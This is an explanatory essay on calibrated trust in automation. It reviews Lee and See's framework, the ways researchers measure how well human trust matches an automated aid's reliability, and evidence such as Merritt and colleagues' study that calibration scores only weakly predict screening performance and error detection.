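# Why measures of calibrated trust in automation often fail to predict performance or error detection

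## What is calibrated trust, and why should it help?

Calibrated trust is trust in an automated system that matches what the system can do. The term comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers have long recommended it as a goal for designers and trainers, reasoning that people who trust a system about as much as it deserves will use it well.

A security screener may judge X-ray images of bags with the help of a computer program that also examines each image and raises an alarm when it detects a likely weapon. The program is a decision aid, an automated system whose recommendations a person may accept or reject. Psychologists also use this job as a laboratory task. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), for instance, 225 participants searched 200 images of luggage for weapons.

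Suppose the screener's aid has a reliability of 90%, meaning it is right nine times in ten. The other cases are aid errors, which are either misses, where the aid doesn't mark a bag that contains a weapon, or false alarms, where it marks a harmless bag.

The single figure of 90% doesn't show how much the aid's reliability can differ between alarms and silences. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bags contain a weapon (far more than at a real checkpoint), and the aid is right about 90% of the armed bags and 90% of the harmless ones. It gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are right. It stays silent on 860 bags and is right about 855 of them, or more than 99%. It seems the screener should trust the aid rather little when it sounds an alarm and a great deal when it doesn't.

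Reliance is acting on the aid's output, whatever the motive. The screener relies on the aid when she opens a bag because of an alarm, and also when she waves one through because there was none. She may do either because she trusts the aid, because the queue is long, or because her supervisor has told her to. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust, by contrast, as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Most later work starts from this definition. It fits the screener's situation because she can't see inside the bag, and a missed weapon would be a disaster.

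### Misuse and disuse

Interest in trust grew out of two opposite kinds of trouble with automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, working at the Catholic University of America and at Honeywell, gave them the names that stuck. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can end in poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. (They also wrote of abuse, by which they meant designers and managers automating a job without regard for what that does to the people left in it.)

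False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignored how rare the dangerous event is. If only five of the 1,000 bags at the imaginary airport held weapons, the same 90%-accurate aid would produce about 100 false alarms and four or five real finds. A screener who then stopped opening marked bags would be making an understandable mistake.

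Lee and See collected cases of both misuse and disuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) applied both terms to decision aids, noting that operators often both under-use such aids and rely on them too much.

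Misuse and disuse describe patterns of behavior. For a single decision, the corresponding terms are over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

### Trust as an attitude

Why trust might provide an explanation depends partly on what the word means, and researchers had used it in several ways. Some meant an expectation about how another party will behave. Others, following an influential 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman on trust in organisations, meant a willingness to be vulnerable to that party. A few meant the act of taking that risk.

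Lee and See distinguished trust from related concepts using a framework that the social psychologists Fishbein and Ajzen had developed for behaviour in general. In this framework, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention shapes behaviour. The screener's belief that her aid is right about nine times in ten is its perceived reliability. That belief, along with others, shapes her attitude of trust. Her trust shapes an intention, such as to give unmarked bags only a quick look, and reliance is what she then does.

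Separating trust from intention and reliance matters because, as Lee and See put it, trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. In their model, a person's intention to rely on automation depends on her trust together with her workload, the perceived risk, the effort of using the automation and her confidence in her own ability. She may then fail to act on that intention because she has no time or because someone has set up the system wrongly. A researcher who treated reliance as trust would record a hurried screener as a trusting one.

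Trust also depends on beliefs about more than the aid's track record. Lee and See list three bases for trust: performance (what the automation does, including how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). A screener who has read an impressive account of the aid's algorithm may trust it more without having seen it judge any bag correctly.

Finally, the model is a loop, because relying on the automation gives the user experience of it, and that experience changes her trust. How much she can learn depends on the kind of system. An operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would have done, whereas a person can watch how well an aid points out targets even while ignoring it. The screener is somewhere in between. She sees every alarm and finds out whether it was right when she opens the bag. But she does not open the bags she clears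 because the aid gave no alarm, so she may never learn of its misses.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits capability, and calibration is the best known. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the automation matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it.

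Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The screener might use three aids in turn that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. If her trust barely changes between them, her resolution is poor, even though her trust may suit the 75% aid very well.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the screener trusts the aid on guns and doubts it on ceramic knives, if it detects guns well and ceramic knives poorly. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops on the morning when the scanner malfunctions and recovers after the repair. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray found partial specificity among operators running a simulated industrial process. Distrust of one function of an automatic component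 spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate, independent component.

At its most specific, trust would rise and fall correctly with every bag, which would mean the screener could tell right advice from wrong case by case. That ability is called discrimination, and trust, as an attitude, may not be precise enough to provide it.

Much later work measures only calibration, leaving out resolution and specificity, which the definitions had already dropped. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) credits Lee and See with codifying calibrated trust and defines it as the accuracy of trust judgments. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) gathers similar definitions from the literature, in which perceived performance matches actual performance or perceived trustworthiness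 matches actual trustworthiness. Researchers measure this match in several ways, from questionnaires to observed behaviour, and *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) found that the choice of measure often limits what a study can show.

### From matched trust to better results

Lee and See graphed trust against capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. They labelled the diagonal "Trust matches system capabilities, leading to appropriate use", and described overtrust as "leading to misuse" and distrust as "leading to disuse". They were more cautious in the caption, where overtrust *may* lead to misuse, and in the text, where good calibration, high resolution and high specificity together *can* reduce misuse and disuse.

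The expectation that has grown up around calibration alone is stronger than that. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The user's trust matches the aid's capability.
2. Trust governs reliance, so the user's reliance follows the aid's capability as well.
3. Because reliance follows capability, the person and the aid together do the task better, and the person catches the aid's errors.

Whether a user's trust matches an aid's capability is an empirical question, but answering it requires some way to compare an attitude with an error rate. The diagonal in Lee and See's graph presupposes that the two share a scale. Whether trust governs reliance is also an empirical question, and Lee and See's own model gives reasons to expect that it does so imperfectly, since workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect reliance. People tend to assume the last step, from calibration to performance. Lee and See's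 graph stops at appropriate use and has no axis for performance. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested this step directly in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*

It is still reasonable to assume that calibrated trust improves performance, as a simple example shows. Suppose a screener's unaided performance, meaning her accuracy on the same task without the aid, is 80%. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, she scores 90% if she trusts it and always follows it, and 80% if she distrusts it and ignores it. With an aid that is right only 60% of the time, following it lowers her score to 60%, while ignoring it keeps her at 80%. A screener whose trust matched each aid would follow the good one and ignore the bad one. She would score 10 points higher with the good aid than someone who always distrusts aids, and 20 points higher with the bad aid than someone who always trusts them.

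Even if the screener's trust matches the aid's capability, she also needs to know her own capability to decide whether to follow it. The 60% aid is worth ignoring because she manages 80% alone, but it is worth following for a novice who manages 50%, even though both have perfectly calibrated trust in it.

Visser and colleagues add a conceptual objection, doubting the common hope that appropriate trust will lead to appropriate reliance. Relying appropriately means using the aid's correct recommendations and disregarding its false ones. Lowering a person's trust makes her less likely to follow false recommendations, but also less likely to follow correct ones. Visser and colleagues think she needs to be able to identify reasons *not* to rely on the aid when relying would be wrong. They suspect that distrust, understood as a separate attitude of vigilance and scepticism that can exist alongside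 trust, could help with this, but they concede that it has been studied far less than trust.

### Task performance and error detection

The final premise was that calibrated trust improves results and helps people catch errors. Writers on calibrated trust often treat these two benefits as the same, but one can occur without the other.

In the earlier example, the aid makes 100 errors on 1,000 bags. A screener who accepts all its recommendations gets 900 bags right and catches none of its errors. A second screener overrules the aid 120 times. He catches 60 of its errors this way but makes 60 of his own, so he also gets 900 bags right. Anyone who looked only at overall task performance would rate the two screeners equally, even though only the second caught any of the aid's errors.

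Even a count of errors caught can mislead, because misses and false alarms have such different consequences. With 50 weapons among the bags, 95 of the aid's errors are false alarms and five are misses. A screener who caught every false alarm, overlooked every miss and otherwise followed the aid would score 99.5% but let five weapons onto the plane.

Overall performance is the natural measure when the human is there to help get as many cases right as possible. But people who supervise automation are often there to guard against its failures, and in that role error detection matters more.

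### From the control room to AI advice

Lee and See trace the idea that trust regulates the use of automation to Thomas Sheridan, who argued in 1975 that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. Bonnie Muir took up the idea, and her 1987 paper is one of two sources that Lee and See cite for calibration as the correspondence between trust and capability. In 1994 she proposed a full model of human trust in machines, which she and Neville Moray tested in their 1996 experiments. Operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even if it did not harm the system's overall performance. Muir and Moray concluded that such ratings could help predict and improve the division of work between operators and automation.

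The idea then spread well beyond control rooms. Lucas and colleagues, who call Lee and See's review the most cited work on trust in automation, extend its model to systems that act as assistants or co-workers. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies the same framework to people who must weigh an AI system's output against a clinician's guidance or their own experience.

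The decision that trust is meant to guide has changed, though. Muir's operators were choosing between automatic and manual control of a process. A general level of trust is a sensible guide to that choice, because an operator can leave a good controller on. A screener with a decision aid, or a patient with an AI system's advice, has to decide again with every recommendation. Even if the screener knows that the aid is right nine times in ten, she can't tell from that whether it is wrong about a particular bag.

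## How is trust calibration measured?

To score how well a screener's trust matches her aid's capability, a researcher has to measure both and compare them. Capability is easy to determine in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides in advance how often the aid will be wrong. Trust is an attitude, so the researcher usually has to ask the screener about it. Most of the problems arise in comparing the two measurements.

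Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed how researchers make that comparison. They started with more than 1,000 papers and kept 96, all reporting online or laboratory studies and published between 1992 and 2023. To qualify, a study had to assess trust in some way, define what the system could do, and match trust to those capabilities. The last condition excluded various healthcare papers, in which the goal was often to raise trust in a system regardless of what it could do.

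Most of the studies varied the aid's reliability. In one, participants worked with an aid that was right 60, 70, 80 or 90% of the time. In another, each participant used an aid whose reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then to 50%, then to zero.

Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways to measure how well trust matches capability. Comparative measures test whether users trust a more reliable aid more than a less reliable one. Correlational measures score how closely trust follows changes in the aid's reliability. Behavioural measures score how far a user's reliance departs from some ideal. Comparative and correlational measures are usually based on users' own reports of their trust.

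### Questions about trust

The most common questionnaire in the survey, used in 16 of the studies, was one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, seven expressing trust in a system and five expressing distrust, and people rate how much they agree with each.

For example, *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a paper on personalised robots, adapted four statements from Jian's scale, including "The robot system is reliable" and "I can trust the robot system". Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average of the four ratings was their trust score.

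That average can hide differences in what people believe about the robot. Another of the four statements concerns whether the robot is trustworthy and follows appropriate norms, which may have little to do with how often it is right. Someone who marks 7 for reliability, 3 for norms and 5 for the other two gets a score of 5, as does someone who marks 5 throughout. The two hold quite different beliefs about the robot's reliability, but a researcher who compared their scores with its error rate would call them equally well calibrated. Measuring Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose) separately would distinguish them. Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analyse the three separately, although two teams that did found that their interventions affected the bases differently.

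Researchers also disagree about whether Jian's scale measures one thing or two. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, because people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Some later researchers therefore reverse the five distrust answers and average all 12, while others keep separate scores. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested the scale on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a self-driving car and a chatbot. The scale reached somewhat acceptable quality only after they dropped some statements and scored trust and distrust separately. A newer eight-statement scale by Hoffman and colleagues did well. If trust and distrust are separate, it's unclear which score should match the aid's reliability.

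Some researchers instead ask a single question or have people move a slider. The answer to one question generally varies more than a score on a tested scale for reasons unrelated to trust. But a single question is quick enough to repeat during a task, and when it is asked can affect the result. In one of the surveyed studies, an aid whose reliability had dropped from 100% to 80% seemed less reliable to its users than an aid that had been at 80% all along. A researcher who asked both groups only once, at the end, would get different calibration scores even though the two aids were by then equally reliable.

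In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that the experiments did not fully include the elements theorists consider essential to trust, such as the user's vulnerability. A student who loses nothing by misidentifying a plant can still fill in a trust questionnaire, but her answers may reflect something other than trust.

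The remaining option is to measure perceived reliability by asking people how many of the aid's recommendations out of 100 were right. The answer is in the same unit as the aid's actual reliability, so the researcher can subtract one from the other. But the difference measures only how accurate a person's belief about the aid is. A baggage screener may know that her aid is right nine times in ten and still not trust it, because she could lose her job over the bag it gets wrong.

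### Comparative measures

The comparative approach is the most common of the three. A researcher might give one group an aid that is right 60% of the time and another group one that is right 90% of the time. She averages the trust ratings in each group and uses an analysis of variance to test whether the averages differ by more than chance would produce, given how much ratings vary within each group. If the more accurate aid received higher ratings, she concludes that trust is calibrated.

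Passing this test is informative because people who trusted every aid equally would fail it. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, users generally distinguish better aids from worse ones.

But the test only concerns the order. Suppose people with the 60% aid think it is right 75% of the time, while people with the 90% aid think it is right 80% of the time. The order is correct, but the first group overestimates its aid and the second underestimates it. Something like this seems to happen in practice, since some of the surveyed studies found that users over-trusted the poor aids and under-trusted the good ones. A purely comparative test would count that as a success, which is why Wischnewski and colleagues advise researchers to avoid comparative measures in particular.

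The result also describes only the group. In 49 of the 96 papers, each participant experienced only one version of the experiment. When the versions differ in the aid's reliability, each participant rates her trust at only one level of reliability. Researchers can report that people trusted the more reliable aid more, but they have no calibration score for any individual, so they can't test whether better-calibrated people did the task better.

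A researcher could have each participant use both the more reliable and the less reliable aid, then subtract their two trust ratings. The difference would give each person a score for how strongly their trust responds to reliability, but a large response isn't necessarily an accurate one.

### Correlational measures

For a correlational measure, the researcher collects trust ratings at several levels of reliability, pairs each rating with the aid's capability at the time, and computes the correlation between the two. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line. If one person gives enough ratings, the researcher can compute a separate score for that person. Trust and capability don't need a common unit, so trust can be rated on a seven-point scale or as a percentage. Wischnewski and colleagues consider this a better way to relate trust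 to capability than comparing groups.

A correlation doesn't measure the level of trust. If a user lowered every rating by 20 points, the correlation would stay the same. It also doesn't measure how much trust changes, because doubling every rating wouldn't affect it.

Researchers can measure the size of the response by computing a slope, the number of points a person's trust rating rises for each point of reliability. Merritt and colleagues use the term *trust sensitivity* for the extent to which a user's trust changes as the aid's reliability changes. They also note that someone whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting. With percentage estimates the ideal slope is 1, so a researcher who treats a higher slope as better will score people above 1 as better than people at the ideal.

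### Behavioural measures

Eighteen of the 96 papers included a behavioural measure. In an experiment by Jensen, Khan and Albayram, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or hand it to an aid. They earned credit for both speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could define an ideal number of images to hand over, given the aid's reliability. Handing over 18 images might then count as over-trust, and handing over 10 as under-trust.

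Unlike a comparative result, this kind of score has a direction. But it measures reliance, and a participant may hand over more images simply to save herself work. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used the same counts, such as how often a user follows an AI system's predictions, to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, although the two concepts differ.

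### Three users of the same aid

An invented example shows how far the scores can disagree even without errors in data collection. An aid is right 80% of the time in the first block of a task, then 85%, 90% and 95% in the next three. After each block, users P, Q and R estimate how often it was right.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Mean error | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
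| Aid's reliability | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | | | |
| P | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 5 | undefined | 0 |
| Q | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of P, Q and R | 72.3 | 77.3 | 82.3 | 87.3 | 7.7 | 1 | 1 |

The mean error is the average distance between the estimate and the aid's reliability, whether the estimate is too high or too low. P misses by 7, 2, 3 and 8 points, and R by 10, 5, 0 and 5, so both average 5 points and count as equally well calibrated by this score. But P hasn't noticed that the aid is improving, while R's estimates rise twice as fast as the aid's reliability.

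Q and R both have perfect correlations, even though Q is 20 points too low in every block. In Lee and See's terms, Q has good resolution but poor calibration. P's correlation can't be calculated because P always gives the same answer, which also means that P has no resolution, though its calibration is fairly good.

The slope differs for all three users, and Q's is the best. But nobody would want to call Q the best calibrated, because Q thinks a 95% accurate aid is right only 75% of the time. The mean error and the slope together describe each user reasonably well, but a researcher who reports only one of them is in effect choosing which kind of user to call calibrated.

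The bottom row has the most misleading numbers. The group's average estimate rises by five points per block, exactly matching the aid, because P's failure to react cancels out R's overreaction. With 30 users of each type instead of one, the averages would be the same and the group would easily pass a comparative test. A reader of the published result would probably assume that the typical user's trust tracks the aid, but this would be true of only a third of the users.

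### A rating has no exchange rate with a percentage

P, Q and R answered in percentages, but most trust questionnaires produce a score on a scale such as 1 to 7, and there is no agreed way to convert that score to a percentage.

Suppose a user rates their trust as 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 for an aid that is right 70% of the time. A researcher who divides 5 by 7 gets 71%, which suggests slight over-trust. Another might count from the bottom of the scale, where 5 is four of six steps up, and get 67%, which suggests slight under-trust. Neither conversion is more correct.

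Both conversions also treat a rating of 7 as belief that the aid is perfect, but a 7 only shows strong agreement with a statement. How readily someone agrees that she can trust something depends on what she could lose by trusting it. She might trust a film recommender that is right 80% of the time but not a parachute that opens 99% of the time, and be well calibrated in both cases.

Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust and capability cannot be compared directly, because they lie on different latent scales (scales for quantities that researchers can only infer). Capability can be called latent even when the experimenter has programmed the aid's errors, because an overall error rate is only one indication of what an aid can do, as the example of the screener with mostly false alarms showed.

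Beltrão et al. (2026) ran two studies to develop a guideline for interpreting scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a questionnaire about people's propensity to trust technology. Such a guideline could help researchers decide what counts as a high score, but they still wouldn't know what error rate that score corresponds to.

### When everyone uses the same aid

Measuring trust and reliability in the same unit doesn't help if everyone uses one aid whose reliability never changes. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time, and four users estimate its reliability at 50, 60, 70 and 80%. Their errors are 40, 30, 20 and 10 points. A researcher finds that users with smaller errors did better at the task and reports that calibration improves performance. But those users also trusted the aid more, so higher trust alone could explain the result.

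With this aid, though, each user's error is 90 minus her estimate, so ranking users by calibration gives the same order as ranking them by trust. The researcher has found that people who thought well of a good aid did better than people who didn't, but she can't tell whether the accuracy of their opinion contributed. To separate the two explanations, she would also need to test a poor aid, where the most trusting users may be the worst calibrated.

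Some users may instead overestimate the aid's reliability. Someone who thinks the aid is perfect has an error of 10 points, the same as someone who says 80%. The researcher could then check whether performance is best among users whose estimates are near 90% and worse on both sides, which would be some evidence that accuracy matters. But the errors are calculated from only the original estimates and a constant, so they add no information, and they no longer show who was too high and who was too low.

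Most of the surveyed studies varied the aid's reliability, but this avoids the problem only if each participant experiences several levels of reliability. If each participant experiences only one, the problem remains within each group, because everyone in the group uses an aid with the same fixed reliability.

Measuring trust repeatedly doesn't show whether it is calibrated either. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers tried adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a constant safe distance from the one in front. They drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust, measured on Jian's scale, rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The drivers may have been learning what the system can do, but the curve would have the same shape if they had settled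 on too much trust.

### An attempt to use ratio scales

Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, hope to solve the unit problem by putting trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales. On a ratio scale, the units are equal and zero means none, so 80 is twice as much as 40.

They designed a computer game in which a player sorts puzzle pieces travelling along a conveyor belt, with help from an automated agent called Otto. In a practice round without Otto, the game adjusts the belt's speed until the player can sort 80% of the pieces alone. Otto then joins for three rounds. It can sort 20% of the pieces in time in one round, 50% in another and 80% in another, and the order is random. The player starts each round with all the work and can pass any share of it to Otto, which gives a continuous measure of reliance. After every 20 pieces, the belt stops and the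 player rates her trust in Otto and in herself. Each correctly sorted piece earns the team one point.

The paper is a plan for a study with about 100 participants, so it has no results. Goroza and colleagues also name a "Calibration Ratio" that would relate trust to reliance, but give no formula for it.

The share of pieces a player hands over is a ratio quantity, because passing on 40% is twice as much as passing on 20%. A trust rating isn't a ratio quantity just because it is a number. A player who rates her trust at 80 doesn't necessarily trust twice as much as one who rates it at 40, and dividing either rating by Otto's capability would give a ratio of two different things.

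It's also doubtful that reliance should equal capability in this game. Suppose a player can sort up to 80 of every 100 pieces without error, and Otto can sort half of whatever she hands over. If she hands over 20 pieces, the team scores 80 + 10 = 90. If she hands over 50, to match Otto's capability of 50%, the team scores 50 + 25 = 75. The second choice would look like perfect calibration because the ratio of reliance to capability is one, even though the team scores less.

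Finally, Otto's only failure is to let pieces go by. It never sorts a piece wrongly, so the game can measure how people divide up work but not whether they can reject bad advice.

### Asking users whether they are calibrated

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, had users judge for themselves how well their trust matched a system's capability. In a survey in South Korea, 342 people each thought of one AI system they had used and rated their agreement with three statements for each concept in the study. The trust calibration statements covered whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. Rehman did not measure any system's performance or record which kinds of system people had in mind.

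People who trusted their system more also felt better calibrated, and the link was strong. A difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in trust went with a difference of 0.63 standard deviations in self-assessed calibration. People who felt better calibrated in turn said they relied more on AI, with a difference of 0.60 standard deviations in reliance for each standard deviation in self-assessed calibration.

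The strong link between the answers and trust is a reason to doubt that the answers have much to do with actual calibration. More trust improves calibration in people who trust the system too little but worsens it in people who already trust it too much. Actual calibration would rise steadily with trust across a whole sample only if nearly everyone trusted their chosen system too little. It seems more likely that people who trust a system are also confident that their trust is justified.

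Rehman concedes that this is possible, even for users whose trust is excessive, and says that the measure captures only perceived calibration. It could still be useful to know who *feels* calibrated, since people who are sure their trust is well placed may have little reason to check it. But finding out whether they are right would require data on the system's performance, which the survey did not include.

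### Should researchers compute calibration at all?

Walker and colleagues think computing calibration may be the wrong aim. They say trust calibration is in theory an objective measurement of the balance between trust and capability, but in practice an assessment of it. They argue that assessing this balance gives more insight into how, why and when people use automation than computing it does.

Their examples come from automated driving and require no calculation. A driver who prepares to take over when she expects a takeover request might count as well calibrated, while a driver who distrusts a car that drives safely and obeys the law is poorly calibrated.

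Two drivers might both say that the car can handle 87% of situations. As they approach roadworks, one looks up and puts her hands near the wheel, while the other keeps reading. Their estimates give them identical calibration scores, even though a passenger could easily tell them apart. The difference the passenger sees is close to what Lee and See call temporal specificity, and a score averaged over a whole drive leaves it out.

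However, the passenger's verdict still requires knowing what the car can do, just as a computed score does. Getting ready to take over at roadworks shows good calibration if the car can't cope with them, but too little trust if it can cope easily. Walker and colleagues seem to accept this, because they also write that calibration is optimal when a user's trust matches the automation's capabilities, and they ask researchers to state how they measured trust in relation to the automation's performance.

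Less obvious cases are harder to settle by assessment. Suppose a car needs its driver's help once in 200 trips, and she watches it closely every time. One observer may say that she trusts it too little because 199 trips are uneventful, while another may say that she is being sensible because one is not. To agree, they would need a scoring rule that sets how much vigilance is reasonable for a given rate of failure. Walker and colleagues list objectivity, meaning consistent scoring across evaluators, among the main requirements for any measure of trust.

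Some uses of calibration, such as automatic alerts to a driver, also need a number rather than an observer's impression. *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* presents a model of how a driver's trust grows after good outcomes and drops after failures, and applies it to simulated driving. The paper proposes thresholds at which the car should alert the driver, before the driver's reliance becomes unsafe.

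An observer also sees only the driver's reliance, and still has to guess at her trust.

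## Do well-calibrated users perform better?

Merritt and colleagues gave each participant calibration scores and checked whether people with better scores also performed better.

Their participants, reportedly 155 students, screened X-ray images of luggage with the help of an automated aid. For each student, the aid's reliability either rose across successive blocks of images, from 80 to 85, 90 and 95%, or fell through the same levels in reverse. This let the researchers score how each student's opinion of the aid changed.

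### Three scores for each user

Perceptual accuracy is how close a user's estimate of the aid's reliability is to its actual reliability. Perceptual sensitivity is how well that estimate follows changes in the aid's reliability. Trust sensitivity is how well the user's trust follows those changes.

As with users P, Q and R, one person can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. A screener whose estimate of the aid's reliability rises exactly in step with its actual reliability has perfect perceptual sensitivity, but if she rates her trust at 5 out of 7 throughout, she has no trust sensitivity.

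Merritt and colleagues related these scores to two outcomes, task performance and failure detection (catching the aid's errors).

The links were weak, and only perceptual accuracy was significantly related to the outcomes. All three scores together reportedly explained about 9% of the variance (how much people's results differ) in task performance and 4% in failure detection.

### What 9% and 4% mean for one user

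The three scores together have a multiple correlation of 0.30 with task performance and 0.20 with failure detection. This is the correlation between people's actual results and the best prediction the three scores allow, and it equals the square root of the share of variance explained.

Assuming results follow a bell curve, a supervisor who uses calibration scores to predict which of two screeners will perform better will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If she predicts which one will catch more of the aid's errors, she will be right about 56% of the time.

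The scores are no better at predicting one person's result. Say screeners average 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A screener whose prediction is one standard deviation above average should score about 86.5%. But the results of screeners with that prediction would still have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the supervisor would be almost as uncertain as before.

Some of the explained variance is probably due to chance. In a typical sample of 155 people, three scores unrelated to failure detection would still explain about 2% of its variance, because the combination of scores is chosen to fit that sample as closely as possible. The standard correction for this lowers the figures from 9% and 4% to about 7% and 2%.

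Chance could also have made the observed correlation smaller than the true one. An ordinary correlation of 0.20 in a sample this size is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.04 to 0.35. Even at the top of that range, calibration would explain only 12% of the variance in failure detection.

### The one score that mattered

Perceptual accuracy, the only calibration score with a significant link to the outcomes, measures what people believe about the aid, which isn't the same as trusting it. Trust sensitivity, the only score that strictly measured trust, had no significant link of its own.

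Later writers have sometimes blurred the distinction between trust and calibrated trust. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), a study of people using an aid to pick out hostile ships, Patton, Wickens and colleagues reason that a person with properly calibrated trust and an aid more accurate than that person should together reach better accuracy. They then cite Merritt and colleagues to caution that people's trust may not predict how well they detect automation failures. But Merritt and colleagues scored calibration, and a person can trust an aid a great deal without that trust being well calibrated.

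Accurate beliefs also may not have caused the better results. A screener who catches an aid's mistakes learns something about how often it makes them, so catching errors may make her estimate more accurate. Or some students may have paid more attention, which would improve both their estimates and their screening.

Merritt and colleagues found that students who were aware of whether the aid was improving or worsening were better calibrated. This fits the idea that attention matters, but it's not very surprising, since the two sensitivity scores mostly measure whether someone notices a change.

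The users who judged the aid more accurately may also have been those who thought more highly of it, as can happen when most users underestimate a good aid. A higher opinion of the aid could explain better task performance, but it is a weaker explanation for better failure detection, because people who follow the aid more should catch fewer of its errors.

### Could the study have missed a stronger link?

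The simplest explanation for these results is that calibration has little effect on performance, but the studies could have missed a larger effect in at least three ways.

One is noise in the scores. Measurement reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. The lower it is, the weaker the score's correlation with anything else. To estimate the true correlation between two scores, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.6, which would be poor, the observed correlations of 0.30 and 0.20 would correspond to true correlations of 0.50 and 0.33.

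That would be a sizeable correction, but it would still leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to an observed 0.20 only if the measurement reliabilities averaged less than 0.3, which would mean that most of the variation in the scores was random.

Failure detection scores are especially noisy because a good aid rarely fails. For instance, over four blocks of 40 images, an aid that is right 80, 85, 90 and 95% of the time makes 8, 6, 4 and 2 errors, or 20 in total. A screener who catches half of such errors in the long run could catch 6 of the 20 in one session and 14 in another.

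The second problem is that the aid's reliability varied by only 15 points between its worst and best blocks, which makes sensitivity hard to measure. Suppose a user's estimates follow the aid's reliability perfectly except for a random error of about 5 points in each block. Her average estimate will usually fall within 5 points of the truth, but her sensitivity, measured as a slope where 1 is ideal, could easily come out anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9. She might seem to have barely noticed the change or to have overreacted to it. This may partly explain why perceptual accuracy did better than the two sensitivity scores.

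The narrow range also limits how much calibration could help. A student who gets 75% right alone should prefer the aid's answer to her own in every block, unless she can tell which answers are wrong. She averages 87.5% by always following the aid, and she gains nothing from knowing whether it is currently right 80% or 95% of the time. If she underestimates its accuracy by 4 points, she will still follow it and get the same score. Only an underestimate large enough to make her ignore the aid would lower her score.

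This seems to me the strongest objection to generalizing from the study, but it applies mainly to task performance. A screener who knows that one answer in five is wrong has more reason to check than one who knows that it's one in twenty. If calibration helps people catch errors by making them suitably watchful, some benefit should have appeared even between 80 and 95% reliability, but the three scores explained least about failure detection.

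The third possibility is a moderator, a factor that determines whether calibration helps. If calibration correlated at 0.4 with failure detection among half of the students and not at all among the rest, the overall correlation would be about 0.2. Unaided skill is a plausible moderator, since a person who can't recognise a weapon gains little from knowing that the aid may have missed one. But a moderator could explain almost any weak result, so there is little reason to accept this explanation until someone identifies a specific factor and tests it.

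### Aids that range from useless to perfect

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada have since used a much wider range. In their experiments, participants look briefly at a grid of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, and decide which colour is more common. An aid also gives an answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, its reliability either rises from 50% (no better than chance) to 100% or falls from 100% to 50%. After every ten images, participants use a slider to rate how much they agree that they can trust the aid.

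In the laboratory's first experiment of this kind, published in *Human Factors* in 2024, trust fell in both groups, even though one group's aid was becoming more reliable. That group's accuracy still rose steadily as the aid improved. The researchers then tested another group, whose aid started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This group's trust rose with reliability, but its accuracy fluctuated between 80 and 85%, and people didn't take full advantage of three blocks with a perfect aid.

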